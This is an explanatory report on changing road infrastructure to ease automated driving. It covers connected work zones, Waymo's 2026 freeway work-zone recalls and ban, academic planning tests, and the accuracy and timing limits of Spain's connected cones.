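# Changing roads to make driving easier for automated cars: connected work zones, separated roads and limits on human driving

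## The driving task and the three proposals for making it easier

An automated vehicle (AV) has a computer that does all the driving within stated limits, without a human driver. As of 2026, the most familiar AVs are robotaxis, which passengers hail by app and which arrive with nobody at the wheel. Developers can extend what these cars can do by improving the sensors and software until the cars can handle roads as they are, or road authorities can change the roads so that the cars have less to perceive, predict and decide. The industry has mostly taken the first approach. Proposals for changing the roads range from putting a radio beacon on a traffic cone to banning human drivers, and they ease quite different parts of the driving task.

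### How an automated vehicle drives

Most AVs carry several kinds of sensor because each kind has its own weakness. Cameras record colour and text, which the car needs to read traffic lights and signs, but they work poorly in glare and darkness. Lidar measures the distance to surfaces by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's speed directly and works in rain and fog, but its picture is coarser.

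Robotaxis usually also carry a stored map, far more detailed than a phone's, that records lane edges, kerbs, stop lines, speed limits and the position of each traffic light. The software matches sensor readings against this map to locate the car much more precisely than it could with satellite positioning alone. The map also makes other tasks easier. *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*, an undated post on Brad Templeton's blog about driverless cars, gives the example of a traffic light with the sun behind it. The software can use the light's mapped position and the car's own position to calculate exactly which pixels in the camera image to check for colour.

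The software uses sensor data and a map to do three jobs many times a second. Perception identifies what is around the car, such as a van, a cyclist, a kerb or a red light. Prediction estimates what each moving object will do over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning then chooses the car's path and speed, weighing the risk of collision against traffic law, comfort and the need to make progress. Some developers now train one large neural network to do much of this together, so the three jobs are less distinct in those systems. Separating them still helps in working out which job a given change to the road would make easier.

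A left turn across oncoming traffic, at an American junction with traffic lights but no separate turning arrow, illustrates the stages. The numbers here are illustrative. In the perception stage, the AV detects a green light, an oncoming car 90 metres away travelling at 13 metres a second (about 30 miles an hour), and a person standing at the kerb of the street it is about to enter. In the prediction stage, it estimates that the car will reach the junction in about seven seconds if it holds its speed, and that the person could plausibly either stay where they are or step onto the crossing. In the planning stage, it calculates that the turn takes five seconds, which would leave about two seconds before the oncoming car arrives.

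That margin holds only if the person stays where they are. If they step out, the AV must stop short of the crossing, which would leave it in the oncoming lane. The planner therefore has to weigh the two forecasts together. A cautious planner waits, but if it always waits, the car never makes the turn. Templeton recalls that Google's car once got stuck at a four-way stop because it kept giving way, and that its programmers had to make it assert its turn.

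An AV may locate a person at the kerb to within centimetres and still predict their intentions poorly, so better sensors alone would not be enough. In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that much of the interaction between pedestrians and drivers in a town is social, sometimes in one direction and often in both. Before stepping out, pedestrians want some sign that the driver has seen them, and they can't get one from an empty driver's seat.

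Road works at the same junction would shift the difficulty to an earlier stage, perception. If cones close the lane the AV was going to enter and a worker waves traffic through on the other side, the stored map is wrong. The AV then has to work out the layout from the cones and the worker's gesture before it can sensibly predict or plan.

### Remote assistance and the operating domain

When a robotaxi's software finds no acceptable way forward, the car can call for remote assistance from a person elsewhere. That person looks at the camera images and typically answers a question or suggests a path, while the onboard computer still does the driving. Remote assistance requires a working data connection, and Templeton expected cars without passengers to avoid places that have none.

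Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, examined the California utilities regulator's data on Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Between July and September 2026, Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the state, about four for every 100 rides. They drove 33.3 million miles in that time, so they stopped about once every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. The total includes stops for every cause, and the share that better-marked road works could prevent is unknown. It also leaves out the more dangerous failure, in which the software misreads a scene and the car drives on without calling for help.

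Developers deal with much of the remaining difficulty by choosing where their cars drive. An AV's operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times in which its developer has designed it to drive itself. The most visible limit is area. In late October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Developers also limit the types of road their cars use. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August, it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) described those tests as the last step before offering freeway routes to the public.

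Regulators can also shrink an operating domain, as California's did in November, and a road authority could in principle enlarge one. A reader of Templeton's post suggested that a street that falls outside the domain around sunset might return to it if the city installed a connected traffic light there.

### Ng and Lin's essay of 2016

The best-known argument for changing the roads is a 2016 Wired essay, *Self-Driving Cars Won't Work Until We Change Our Roads—And Attitudes*. Andrew Ng and Yuanqing Lin wrote it while working at Baidu, a Chinese search company that was developing its own driverless car. Ng was Baidu's chief scientist, and Lin directed its deep-learning institute.

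Ng and Lin argued that computers perceive the world differently from people and so, for the near future, will not drive as people do. Highways Magazine, which quoted their essay at length, lists the strengths and weaknesses they saw in computer drivers. A computer never tires or loses attention, has no blind spots and reacts faster than a person. But it could not reliably understand a construction worker's hand gestures, or tell the colour of a traffic light with the sun directly behind it. It also would not slow down when children were standing near an ice cream van. Ng and Lin thought it unrealistic to train computers to overcome all of these weaknesses, and proposed changing roads to compensate for some of them.

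Their first example was road works, where construction workers could carry wireless beacons or use apps that give cars electronic instructions in place of hand signals. Contractors could file their plans in advance to give the companies running the cars time to prepare for a complicated site. Emergency vehicles would need a clear way to communicate with AVs, since sirens and flashing lights are meant for human drivers. SlashGear's *Baidu: 'modest' city changes needed for self-driving future* reports that Ng also wanted lane markings kept clear and extra traffic signals at certain junctions, so at least one was always visible. He also wanted the cars to look distinctive, so that other people would adjust their expectations as they do around a learner driver.

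Ng and Lin compared this to the arrival of the railway. Trains cannot swerve, so people learned not to stand on the tracks and built level crossings with lights and bells. The comparison suggests a more radical change than Ng and Lin proposed, because a railway works largely by keeping everyone else off it. They asked for "only modest changes" to roads, after which human and automated drivers would share the same network.

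Templeton's own rule is that developers should never count on anyone changing the road for them. He remarked that the press had read Ng and Lin's essay as demanding far more than it did, and he disagreed with it on particulars. He thought lane paint was irrelevant, since Google's car located itself partly by cracks and worn markings and did slightly worse on a smooth, freshly painted surface. He expected maps and better cameras to deal with traffic lights, and remote human helpers to deal with gestures that the software could not interpret. He agreed with Ng and Lin about road works. He had himself proposed that crews log a closure before putting out the cones, which he considered cheap and very doable.

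The Christian Science Monitor's *The success of autonomous cars will depend on how fast we upgrade our roads* (2016) observed that governments would have to pay for road upgrades up front, and that Baidu, which hoped to sell driverless cars, stood to gain from persuading them to do so. Baidu's interest is a reason to check the engineering claim, though a critic with no stake in the company's plans partly accepted it. Ng later asked for changes in behaviour as well as equipment, urging pedestrians to be "lawful", as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

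### Three changes to the road

Connected work zones are the proposal most similar to Ng and Lin's beacons. A work zone is a stretch of road where cones, signs, barriers or workers temporarily replace the normal layout and rules. In a connected one, the crew or its equipment also reports the closure electronically. This makes perception easier and corrects the stored map. At the junction described above, the AV would receive a report that its lane had closed before any cone came into view, and could plan another route. The report would not help it predict whether a worker was about to step backwards into the road.

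A second proposal is to separate AVs from other road users, on roads or lanes where barriers or rules keep pedestrians and other traffic out. This would mainly make prediction easier. In the left-turn example, there would be no crossing and nobody at the kerb, which would remove the uncertainty that made the two-second margin unreliable. The car would still need nearly the same perception abilities, because it would have to detect a person who climbs the barrier or a load that falls off a lorry. Such events would be rarer, though, and most of the remaining traffic would move in the same direction and follow the same rules.

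Limiting human driving is the most far-reaching of the three proposals. In *Driving in the Networked Age*, Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of LinkedIn, called for "prohibiting human-driven cars in many contexts" and expected the public to demand such prohibitions in time. He would leave people race tracks, large reserves and very remote public roads to drive on for pleasure. A ban would make prediction easier, since software behaves more regularly than a hurried commuter, and would also let cars coordinate. The oncoming car in the example could send its intended speed by radio, or agree to slow down and let the AV turn. In mixed traffic, where automated and human-driven vehicles share the same lanes, the AV has to infer the other car's intentions from its movement. With one human driver in the oncoming lane, the AV would have to guess again, so the benefit depends on how complete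 the ban is. Even under a complete ban, the AV would have to predict what the person at the kerb will do.

### Robotaxi service in late 2026

Ten years after the essay, robotaxis are common in some American cities. Waymo was operating in 15 of them in late October 2026, with another 15 next in line (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). A few weeks later, the company counted 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). By the company's figures, weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). In California alone, the cars completed 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard calls it Waymo's busiest month on record in the state.

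This service grew mainly on ordinary streets, among pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Waymo has offered freeway rides in only five areas (the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), and it stopped them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. They began to return on 29 July, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The pause is a rough natural experiment in how much the service depends on freeways. In June, without freeway rides, Waymo still provided about 315,000 rides a week in California, some 5 per cent below April's peak. Hubbard estimates that the number fell further in July and August, to around 288,000, before the September record. He links the dip to the pause, but even at its lowest the service kept nearly nine-tenths of its April volume.

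The return ended on 11 November, when the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", in a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The company suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, though ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) notes that it kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel. The rides were still suspended at the end of the month, and Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) observed that the roads everyone had expected to be easiest for AVs were proving the hardest. Templeton, too, had once called highways the simplest class of road apart from the speed.

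Taken literally, the title of Ng and Lin's essay was wrong, because self-driving cars do work in many cities on roads that nobody rebuilt for them. Yet the failure that has twice taken them off the freeways is the first on the essay's list. What would road changes add to a service that already works without them nearly everywhere it runs, and could better software provide the same thing sooner?

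## Why road works are hard for automated cars

Cars with automated features drove into road works well before Waymo's freeway trouble of 2026. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists three earlier cases. In 2017 a Tesla Model S running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, failed to recognise road signs and crossed a temporary barrier. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, entered an active construction site. In 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 with driver assistance switched on did not slow down for road works on a highway, and three people died. A human driver was still responsible for watching the road in the Tesla and the Xiaomi, so only the Cruise car was an AV as this report uses the term.

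Work zones are dangerous for human drivers too. Zhang, Ergan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones*, give estimates for the United States in 2023 of 101,000 work-zone crashes, roughly 39,000 injuries and about 900 deaths. These figures cover every kind of crash, nearly all involving human drivers, and do not separate out the mistake that led Waymo to stop driving on freeways.

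### How a work zone upsets each stage of driving

An AV's stored map shows the road as it was when the company last surveyed it. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, describes how crews then narrow the lanes or shift them sideways, turn the shoulder into a travel lane, move entry and exit ramps, and send traffic along detours that appear on no map. An AV that relies too heavily on its map will plan a path along a lane that no longer exists, but if it ignores the map whenever its cameras disagree, it will have no map to help it in glare and heavy rain, when it needs one most.

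Paint causes a similar conflict. In a work zone, cones overrule the painted lane lines, but the old lines often stay visible, so the car detects two sets of boundaries and has to work out which one applies. An earlier system from the Carnegie Mellon group switched between three modes: following the map, the painted lane, or the edge of the work zone. Engineers can inspect such a system and explain what it did. But Sahu and colleagues point out that the car must first identify the right mode, and switching rules written for familiar layouts may not suit an unfamiliar one.

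An automated car has to infer where the edge of a work zone is. Unlike a painted line, a row of cones has gaps, which on a freeway may be several car lengths long. Human drivers treat the row as a wall, but software has to decide which cones belong together, and it can group too many or too few. One geometric method draws an outline around all the nearby work-zone objects, like a rubber band stretched round a group of pegs. If there are cones on both sides of an open lane, the outline can include the lane, and the car then treats the road as blocked. The opposite error is to treat each cone as a separate obstacle and the gaps between cones as drivable.

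Work zones have too many possible layouts for a developer to teach a car each one. *ROADWork* (2024), a dataset presented at a major computer-vision conference in 2025, contains images and video of work zones in 18 US cities. *WZPlanner* counts more than 5,000 work zones in the dataset, with 4,375 videos, 9,650 still frames and labels for 15 types of object. *ROADWork* concludes that no two work zones are truly alike. It also argues that recognising the objects is not enough, since a car can identify every cone, sign and lorry in view and still not know where it may drive. General driving datasets offer little to learn from, because work-zone objects are sparse even in the roughly 40,000 samples of nuScenes, one of the most widely used.

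Automated cars also have to remember hand signals, because a police officer or worker may raise a hand once and then turn away, whereas a traffic light stays red for as long as the car has to wait. In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall to improve its cars' response to manual commands at junctions. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer, and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The car had apparently understood the gesture but did not treat the command as still in force. Waymo finished the software update on 6 November.

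People and vehicles are harder to predict in a work zone because they move differently there. Workers stand in or beside the travel lane, and a construction lorry may pull out through a gap in the cones. Drivers merge late when a lane ends. Zhang and colleagues add that city streets may have no room for a standard layout, and that short jobs often have less warning and protection, which leaves everyone less time to react.

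An automated car can perceive road works correctly and still plan a bad path. A planner typically gives each possible path a penalty and chooses the lowest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lorry ahead brakes hard. Staying behind it carries a penalty of 8 for the risk of hitting it. Moving between two cones into the closed lane carries a penalty of 5, mostly for the risk of clipping a cone. The car therefore drives into the closed lane, where the penalty is low because the crew has cleared the traffic out.

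If engineers raised the penalty for entering a work zone to 50, the car would brake instead. But the higher penalty makes no difference if the software has not recognised the work zone, because the lane then looks empty. If the penalty is so high that the car never crosses a line of cones, the car will also get stuck when a worker waves it across one, and it will not swerve into the closed lane to avoid a collision.

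### Waymo's recall of June 2026

The best-documented case involved both kinds of failure. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis, all of its cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The recall was mainly a software update to cars that Waymo itself owns, so none had to go to a garage. Waymo described what had happened in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

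The first six events were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo's cars did not recognise ramp closure signs, drove past them and entered freeway work zones. Contractors had planned these closures, so published closure data could in principle have warned the cars before they reached the signs. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its cars' ability to identify closures.

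On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into adjacent freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, posted video of the ride and described the car speeding up among construction trucks while police chased it (SFist, 2026). SFist adds that a second video showed a remote operator taking over before this happened. If so, the operator's help did not keep the car out of the work zone. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Slade as recalling that "the Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Merging traffic might push the car's planning software towards an empty lane. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that none of the 13 events led to a collision or an injury.

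Waymo gave two causes, joined by "and/or": failing to recognise the construction zone, and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". It did not say which events had which cause, though its description of the Phoenix cases suggests recognition failures. An electronic message from a connected work zone directly addresses the first cause, but it helps with the second only if the car's planning software gives the message enough weight against other hazards, such as a lorry braking ahead.

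The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 8 June. The filing that NHTSA received on 17 June outlined the remedy briefly, and an amended version of 2 July gave the details. The new software recognises freeway work zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. It also improves the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Separately, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned work zones that its cars might enter and to let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one, so the remedy relied partly on information from outside the car.

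The filing and the press give different dates for the return to freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that it began updating the cars on 16 June, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. But Holt reported that freeway rides returned on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Most likely, the cars drove on freeways for about a month without public riders before Waymo reopened the service, the same order it planned for Dallas. Even in July, riders had to register their interest and wait for approval.

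The remedy failed on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, as reported in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". California's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed. It has set no date for lifting its ban and first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

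Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November, the same day as its recall over hand signals. By then, 4,488 cars were affected. Waymo was still working on the freeway remedy when Claims Journal reported the filings. The new recall is fairly strong evidence that one round of software and operational changes was not enough. It is weaker evidence about whether those changes helped, because the June remedy may have prevented many uncounted entries into closed lanes.

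### A rough failure rate

When Waymo paused its freeway rides in May, it said that its cars safely navigate construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day", according to SFist. At that rate, they would have passed about 380,000 work zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The 13 reported events would then amount to roughly one failure for every 29,000 work zones.

This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The 10,000 work zones a day are on every kind of road, while the 13 events were all on freeways, where the cars do only part of their driving. If we assume, purely for illustration, that one work zone in ten was on a freeway, the freeway rate would be one in 2,900. Waymo had also restricted freeway driving for some of the period, which reduced the number of freeway work zones the cars met. But the failure rate might be lower over a longer period, because this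 one starts and ends on days with failures. The count of 13 could also be too low, because the company said its committee had considered "other events" as well.

One failure in tens of thousands of work zones is a small risk for a single passenger, but across the fleet it amounts to one entry about every three days. If the rate stayed the same, entries would rise in proportion to the number of work zones the cars passed, and Waymo was aiming for a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026.

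The failures were also clustered, which an average does not show. Twelve of the 13 fell on two dates, and in November three cars entered the same closure. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake wherever they meet the same layout, whereas human drivers make mistakes separately and for different reasons. The risk is probably concentrated at a few confusing sites, where one car after another goes wrong. This makes warnings more valuable, since a report sent after the first car's error could keep the rest of the fleet away.

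### Published tests of driving through work zones

Outside researchers cannot run Waymo's software, so they test models they can obtain or build. Liao and colleagues tested vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on images and text together. Some car makers, including Li Auto and Geely, have begun adding such models to their driving systems, hoping that broad knowledge of the world will help in unusual scenes. The researchers gave six models images from ROADWork and asked each to plan a path. Three were general models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 2.5) and three were designed for driving (SimLingo, RoboTron-Drive and DriveLM).

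The models failed to produce a correct path in 68 per cent of cases. A case counted as a failure if the planned path differed from the reference path by more than 50 pixels on average and by more than 100 pixels at its far end. The researchers counted a scenario as failed if more than half of its cases were failures. The scenario failure rate ranged from about 70 per cent for GPT-4o to 82 per cent for SimLingo, and the models designed for driving did no better than the general ones.

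The study's limit of 100 pixels is a crude criterion. That can be a small distance close to the car and more than a lane's width further away, and a path can differ from the reference and still be safe. Qwen2.5-VL's average error at the end of the path was 286 pixels in work zones and 106 on ordinary scenes from nuScenes. The model did much worse in work zones, but its average error was above the limit even on ordinary scenes.

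Liao and colleagues also built REACT-Drive, a system to reduce these failures. It turns past failures into written rules and short programs, then looks up the most similar past case when the car meets a new scene. This cut the average error to about a third of the models' error without it, and errors were also lower in data from 15 real work zones. The system took 0.58 seconds to produce each plan, during which a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 17 metres.

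A test in which the software drives the car is more informative, because small errors can build up until the car hits something. Sahu and colleagues ran one in CARLA, a driving simulator, using 76 work zones they modelled on transport authorities' layouts. They repeated each in clear weather, fog and storm. They compared two versions of their own network, BF++, with two existing systems on the 211 routes that all four drove. The driving score is a mark out of 100 that combines the distance completed with deductions for collisions and other faults. The success rate is the share of routes the car finished properly.

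| System | Driving score | Success rate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF++ with camera and lidar | 64.4 | 34.3% | 47 |
| BF++ with camera | 63.0 | 31.3% | 45 |
| SimLingo | 59.3 | 37.4% | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 26.1 | 1.5% | about 244 |

BF++ had the best driving scores. SimLingo finished more routes properly but also collided more often. All four systems finished fewer than two in five routes properly. Both versions of BF++, including the "camera" version, used a separate simulated lidar to control their speed. That speed was nominally 8.9 metres a second, or 20 miles an hour, so the test provides little evidence about freeways.

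The BF++ network detected work-zone edges less accurately than painted lanes in every comparison, and the gap was wider on unfamiliar roads and real images. The researchers tested whether it could place both to within half a metre and scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections. In the simulated towns where it had trained, it scored 0.97 for lanes and about 0.72 for work-zone edges. In simulated towns it had not seen, the scores fell to about 0.5 for lanes and 0.17 for work-zone edges. After further training on real images, it scored 0.51 to 0.55 for work-zone edges at a site held back for testing, compared with almost 0.9 for lanes and 0.99 for the path to drive.

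Zhang and colleagues tested how well a model could predict drivers' paths through work zones. They recorded 1,183 drives by 33 people aged 18 to 34, using a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. At one of the three types of site, a person in a virtual-reality headset played a worker setting out cones. The six conditions were a standard lane closure, the same closure with no warning sign, rain, a curved road, night, and surrounding traffic made up of trucks. The researchers' model, WZDrive, used two seconds of driving to propose six possible paths for the next five seconds. The closest of the six was off by an average of 1.09 metres over the five seconds, and by 2.12 metres at the end. The final error was 13 per cent smaller than that of the best existing model, but still more than half the width of a typical American freeway lane. Some of that error may lie along the lane rather than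 across it.

WZDrive predicts what a human driver will do, using that driver's steering, pedal use and gaze. A driver-assistance system could measure all of these in its own car, but a robotaxi cannot observe them in the car next to it, so it would have to make its predictions with less information than WZDrive had.

These figures do not estimate how often commercial AVs fail, because robotaxis also have stored maps and remote assistance, and their developers can train on far more driving than a university can collect. If Waymo's cars had failed in two-thirds of work zones, the company would have had thousands of incidents a day. The academic tests are better evidence of which part of the task is hard. BF++ struggled to find the edges of unfamiliar work zones, a problem that resembles the recognition fault in Waymo's recall. Connected cones would help most directly with this problem, by reporting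 where the edge is. The tests do not isolate the fault of priorities, in which a car drives into a closed lane to avoid something else.

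## Cones and beacons that report their position

A connected cone is a cone or beacon that reports its position and status electronically, to a server or directly to vehicles. It contains a satellite-positioning receiver, a transmitter and a battery. Spain certified its first two models in 2026, under a scheme that at first sent little more than a location. American trials have sent cars much more information, including the shape of the temporary lane, though mostly in demonstrations and at low speed.

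### From the cone to the car

Before a crew closes a motorway lane, a worker sets out the cone and switches it on. A receiver in the cone times the signals from several satellites and calculates its latitude and longitude, usually to within a few metres. The result is rarely exact because the atmosphere delays the signals slightly, and bridges, barriers and parked lorries reflect them. The cone then transmits a short message containing its position, the time and an identity number.

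Some cones send this message over the mobile phone network to a server. The server can check that the sender is authorised, the position is plausible and the message is recent, then add the roadworks to a public data feed. Navigation companies, car makers and the operators of electronic road signs take the feed and pass the warning on. Robotaxis already have a data connection for remote assistance, so they can receive the warning an hour's drive from the roadworks. But each step adds delay, and a cone without mobile coverage cannot send the message.

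Other equipment broadcasts by radio to nearby vehicles. This is a form of V2X ("vehicle to everything"), which covers radio messages between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or people. At a work zone, the transmitter is usually a roadside unit, a fixed or portable radio beside the road. Its messages arrive within a fraction of a second and need no mobile network, but they typically reach only a few hundred metres, and the car must have a compatible receiver.

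However the message arrives, the car's software has to match the reported position to its stored map. This is easy on an isolated country road, but where a slip road runs beside a motorway, or the opposite carriageway is a few metres away, the position could be on either one. The software then needs more information to tell which.

The car can then change its route or its path. To change its route, the software marks the road as closed and picks another, provided the car has not passed the last exit. This takes little information, and a report matched to the right ramp might have been enough in Waymo's Phoenix incidents. To change its path, the car stays on the road and slows down, merges early or follows a shifted lane. To prevent the Bay Area incidents, a message would have had to identify the closed lane.

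### Spain's connected cones

Spain's traffic authority, the Dirección General de Tráfico (DGT), presented its connected cones on 24 October 2022. Before then, contractors reported road works to the authorities by hand and drivers got no live information about them, according to Netun, a Spanish company that sells a connected cone. The DGT (2022) said that when a crew starts work and activates the cone, a traffic incident opens automatically at its control centre.

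DGT's *Resolución de 21 de octubre de 2022* (2022) set out the technical protocol. The service was voluntary and was mainly meant to protect maintenance workers. A contractor first obtains a digital certificate from the DGT to access the national access point, the public database through which Spain shares road and traffic data. The cone's messages go to the DGT's platform for connected vehicles, and anyone can use the resulting data for free.

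Each message has 11 fields. Two are identity numbers, for the event and the beacon, and three give the time, longitude and latitude. A sixth rates the quality of the satellite fix by how well the satellites were spread across the sky, since a receiver makes larger errors when they are bunched together. The other five are codes for the type of beacon, the device, its use, the type of vehicle and the speed. The last two are always zero for a cone, so the DGT probably adapted a format it had designed for vehicles, such as the one for the breakdown beacons that Spanish drivers must now carry.

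The 2022 format has no field for the closed lane, the direction of traffic, the length of the works or a temporary speed limit. Grace (2026), in *“Smart cones” in Spain now warn drivers of roadworks in real time*, writes that warnings could include lane closures, lower speed limits and diversions, depending on what the cones transmit. A cone that followed this format could transmit none of these, so the details would have to come from another source, such as a contractor's plan.

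The resolution also allowed a satellite positioning error of at most 5 metres and a message age of at most 30 seconds, and it set the refresh interval at 5 minutes. Devices had to synchronise their clocks with the Spanish Navy's observatory, which keeps the country's official time, because a server can calculate a message's age correctly only if its clock agrees with the sender's.

More than three years passed between the launch and the first approved products. On 17 January 2025 the DGT issued another resolution on the protocol and data format. Its title refers to works on the road, while the 2022 title referred to the places where people were working. Laboratories tested the first two models against the 2025 version. LCOE's *Certificado de cumplimiento* (2026), signed on 22 May, covers a cone from API Movilidad, a road-maintenance contractor that decided to make its own. IDIADA's *Certificado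 de cumplimiento* (2026), dated 3 June, covers Netun's NDS-C01. Both certificates confirm compliance, but neither gives a measured accuracy or delay.

DGT's *Tráfico intensifica la vigilancia sobre los tramos de carreteras en obras* (2026) describes how the DGT expects to use connected cones. The contractor reports the start and end of the works through the cone, and drivers get the warning on electronic signs or in a connected car. The DGT calls the cones a pillar of "cooperative and automated" mobility, but every use it describes is a warning to a human driver. The same press release mentions new Spanish rules that require authorities and road operators to report closures and works electronically. Under those rules, which the DGT (2026) had announced on 2 June, the national access point is the central store for data on closed roads and lanes. Connected cones are one way for a contractor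 to supply that data.

The DGT plans to introduce the cones gradually, starting with selected works and high-risk areas, and ordinary cones and signs will stay in place. It presented the scheme at the world congress on intelligent transport systems in South Korea in October 2026 (DGT, 2026). The scheme could become large, since Spain has about 23,000 road maintenance jobs a year, according to an official figure quoted by Otero (2026) in *Es oficial*.

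Crash statistics will be slow to show whether the cones work. Provisional figures for 2025 list 154 crashes connected with road maintenance, 26 of which involved workers on foot. In 2024, when no certified cone was in use, the DGT (2025) counted 142 such crashes, 23 of them involving workers on foot. If the cones prevented a fifth of the crashes involving workers on foot, the yearly count would fall from 26 to about 21, a smaller change than chance alone commonly produces from one year to the next. The DGT could learn more quickly by comparing vehicle speeds on the approach to similar works with and without connected cones.

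### Why five metres is too much for steering

A motorway lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so the 2022 limit allowed an error wider than a lane. If a crew closed the right-hand lane of a three-lane carriageway and placed the cone on the line between the right and middle lanes, an error of 5 metres to the left would put the cone's reported position 1.5 metres inside the left-hand lane. An AV that relied on the report would treat the middle lane as closed too. An error of 5 metres to the right would put the reported position on the hard shoulder, and the closed lane would appear open.

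The maximum position error was five metres, and a cone under an open sky will often be more accurate than that. But the car's only indication of a report's accuracy is the rough quality rating in the message.

Using more cones reduces only some of the error in their reported positions. If 20 cones in a row all reported, software could fit a line through them, and random errors would largely cancel out. But the cones also share some errors, because signals from the same satellites pass through nearly the same atmosphere to reach each one. Averaging doesn't remove these shared errors, so the fitted line would have the right shape but be perhaps a metre or two to one side.

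Surveyors correct shared errors by placing a fixed receiver at a known position. The difference between that position and the satellite reading is the error at that moment, and other receivers nearby can subtract it. Under an open sky, this can reduce the error to a few centimetres. It requires better receivers and a continuous supply of corrections, which add to the cost and power consumption of cones and beacons that lorries regularly knock over.

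Even with a perfect receiver, the 2022 format would have been too coarse for steering. It records coordinates in degrees to five decimal places. One unit in the last place is about 1.1 metres north to south and, at Madrid's latitude, about 0.85 metres east to west, so rounding alone can shift the cone's reported position by up to 0.7 metres. The resolution also specifies the European coordinate system (ETRS89) in one annex and the global one (WGS 84) in the other. The European system moves with the continent, about 2.5 centimetres a year, so the two have moved roughly 90 centimetres apart since 1989. Neither error matters for a warning of works ahead.

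To guide a car within its lane from cone positions alone, those positions would need to be accurate to roughly 10 to 35 centimetres, about 15 to 50 times better than the 2022 limit. An AV 2 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.75 metres to spare on each side. Suppose the car can locate itself to within 0.2 metres and its steering keeps it within 0.2 metres of the planned path. In the worst case those errors add up, leaving 0.35 metres for the error in the cone's position, or 0.1 metres if the crew has narrowed the lane to 3 metres. Sahu and colleagues used a looser tolerance of half a metre to score their network's detection of work-zone edges, but their car could keep correcting its estimate as it got closer.

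A message can avoid much of this problem by naming the closed lane. If the crew enters "right lane closed for 400 metres", the position only has to show roughly where the closure starts, so an error of 5 metres along the road hardly matters. The car can then use its cameras and lidar to look for the cones in the expected place. But the accuracy of the information now depends on the person who enters it, who may pick the wrong lane.

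### How old a message can be

The table shows how far a car travels before it receives information of a given age. The speeds include 120 km/h, the limit on Spanish motorways.

| Age of the information | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h | At 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1.4 m | 2.8 m | 3.3 m |
| 1 second | 14 m | 28 m | 33 m |
| 30 seconds | 420 m | 830 m | 1 km |
| 5 minutes | 4.2 km | 8.3 km | 10 km |

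The last two rows correspond to the limits in Spain's 2022 protocol. If the 2025 resolution tightened them, the distances shrink in proportion. The two delays can also add up: if a worker moves a cone just after it has reported, and the new position isn't sent until the next scheduled message, the correct position may take five and a half minutes to appear. A car at 100 km/h covers 9.2 kilometres in that time.

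These distances matter only when the cones' positions change. If nobody has touched the cones since eight in the morning, a five-minute-old report is still accurate at noon. The risk is greatest while the crew is setting out, moving or collecting the cones.

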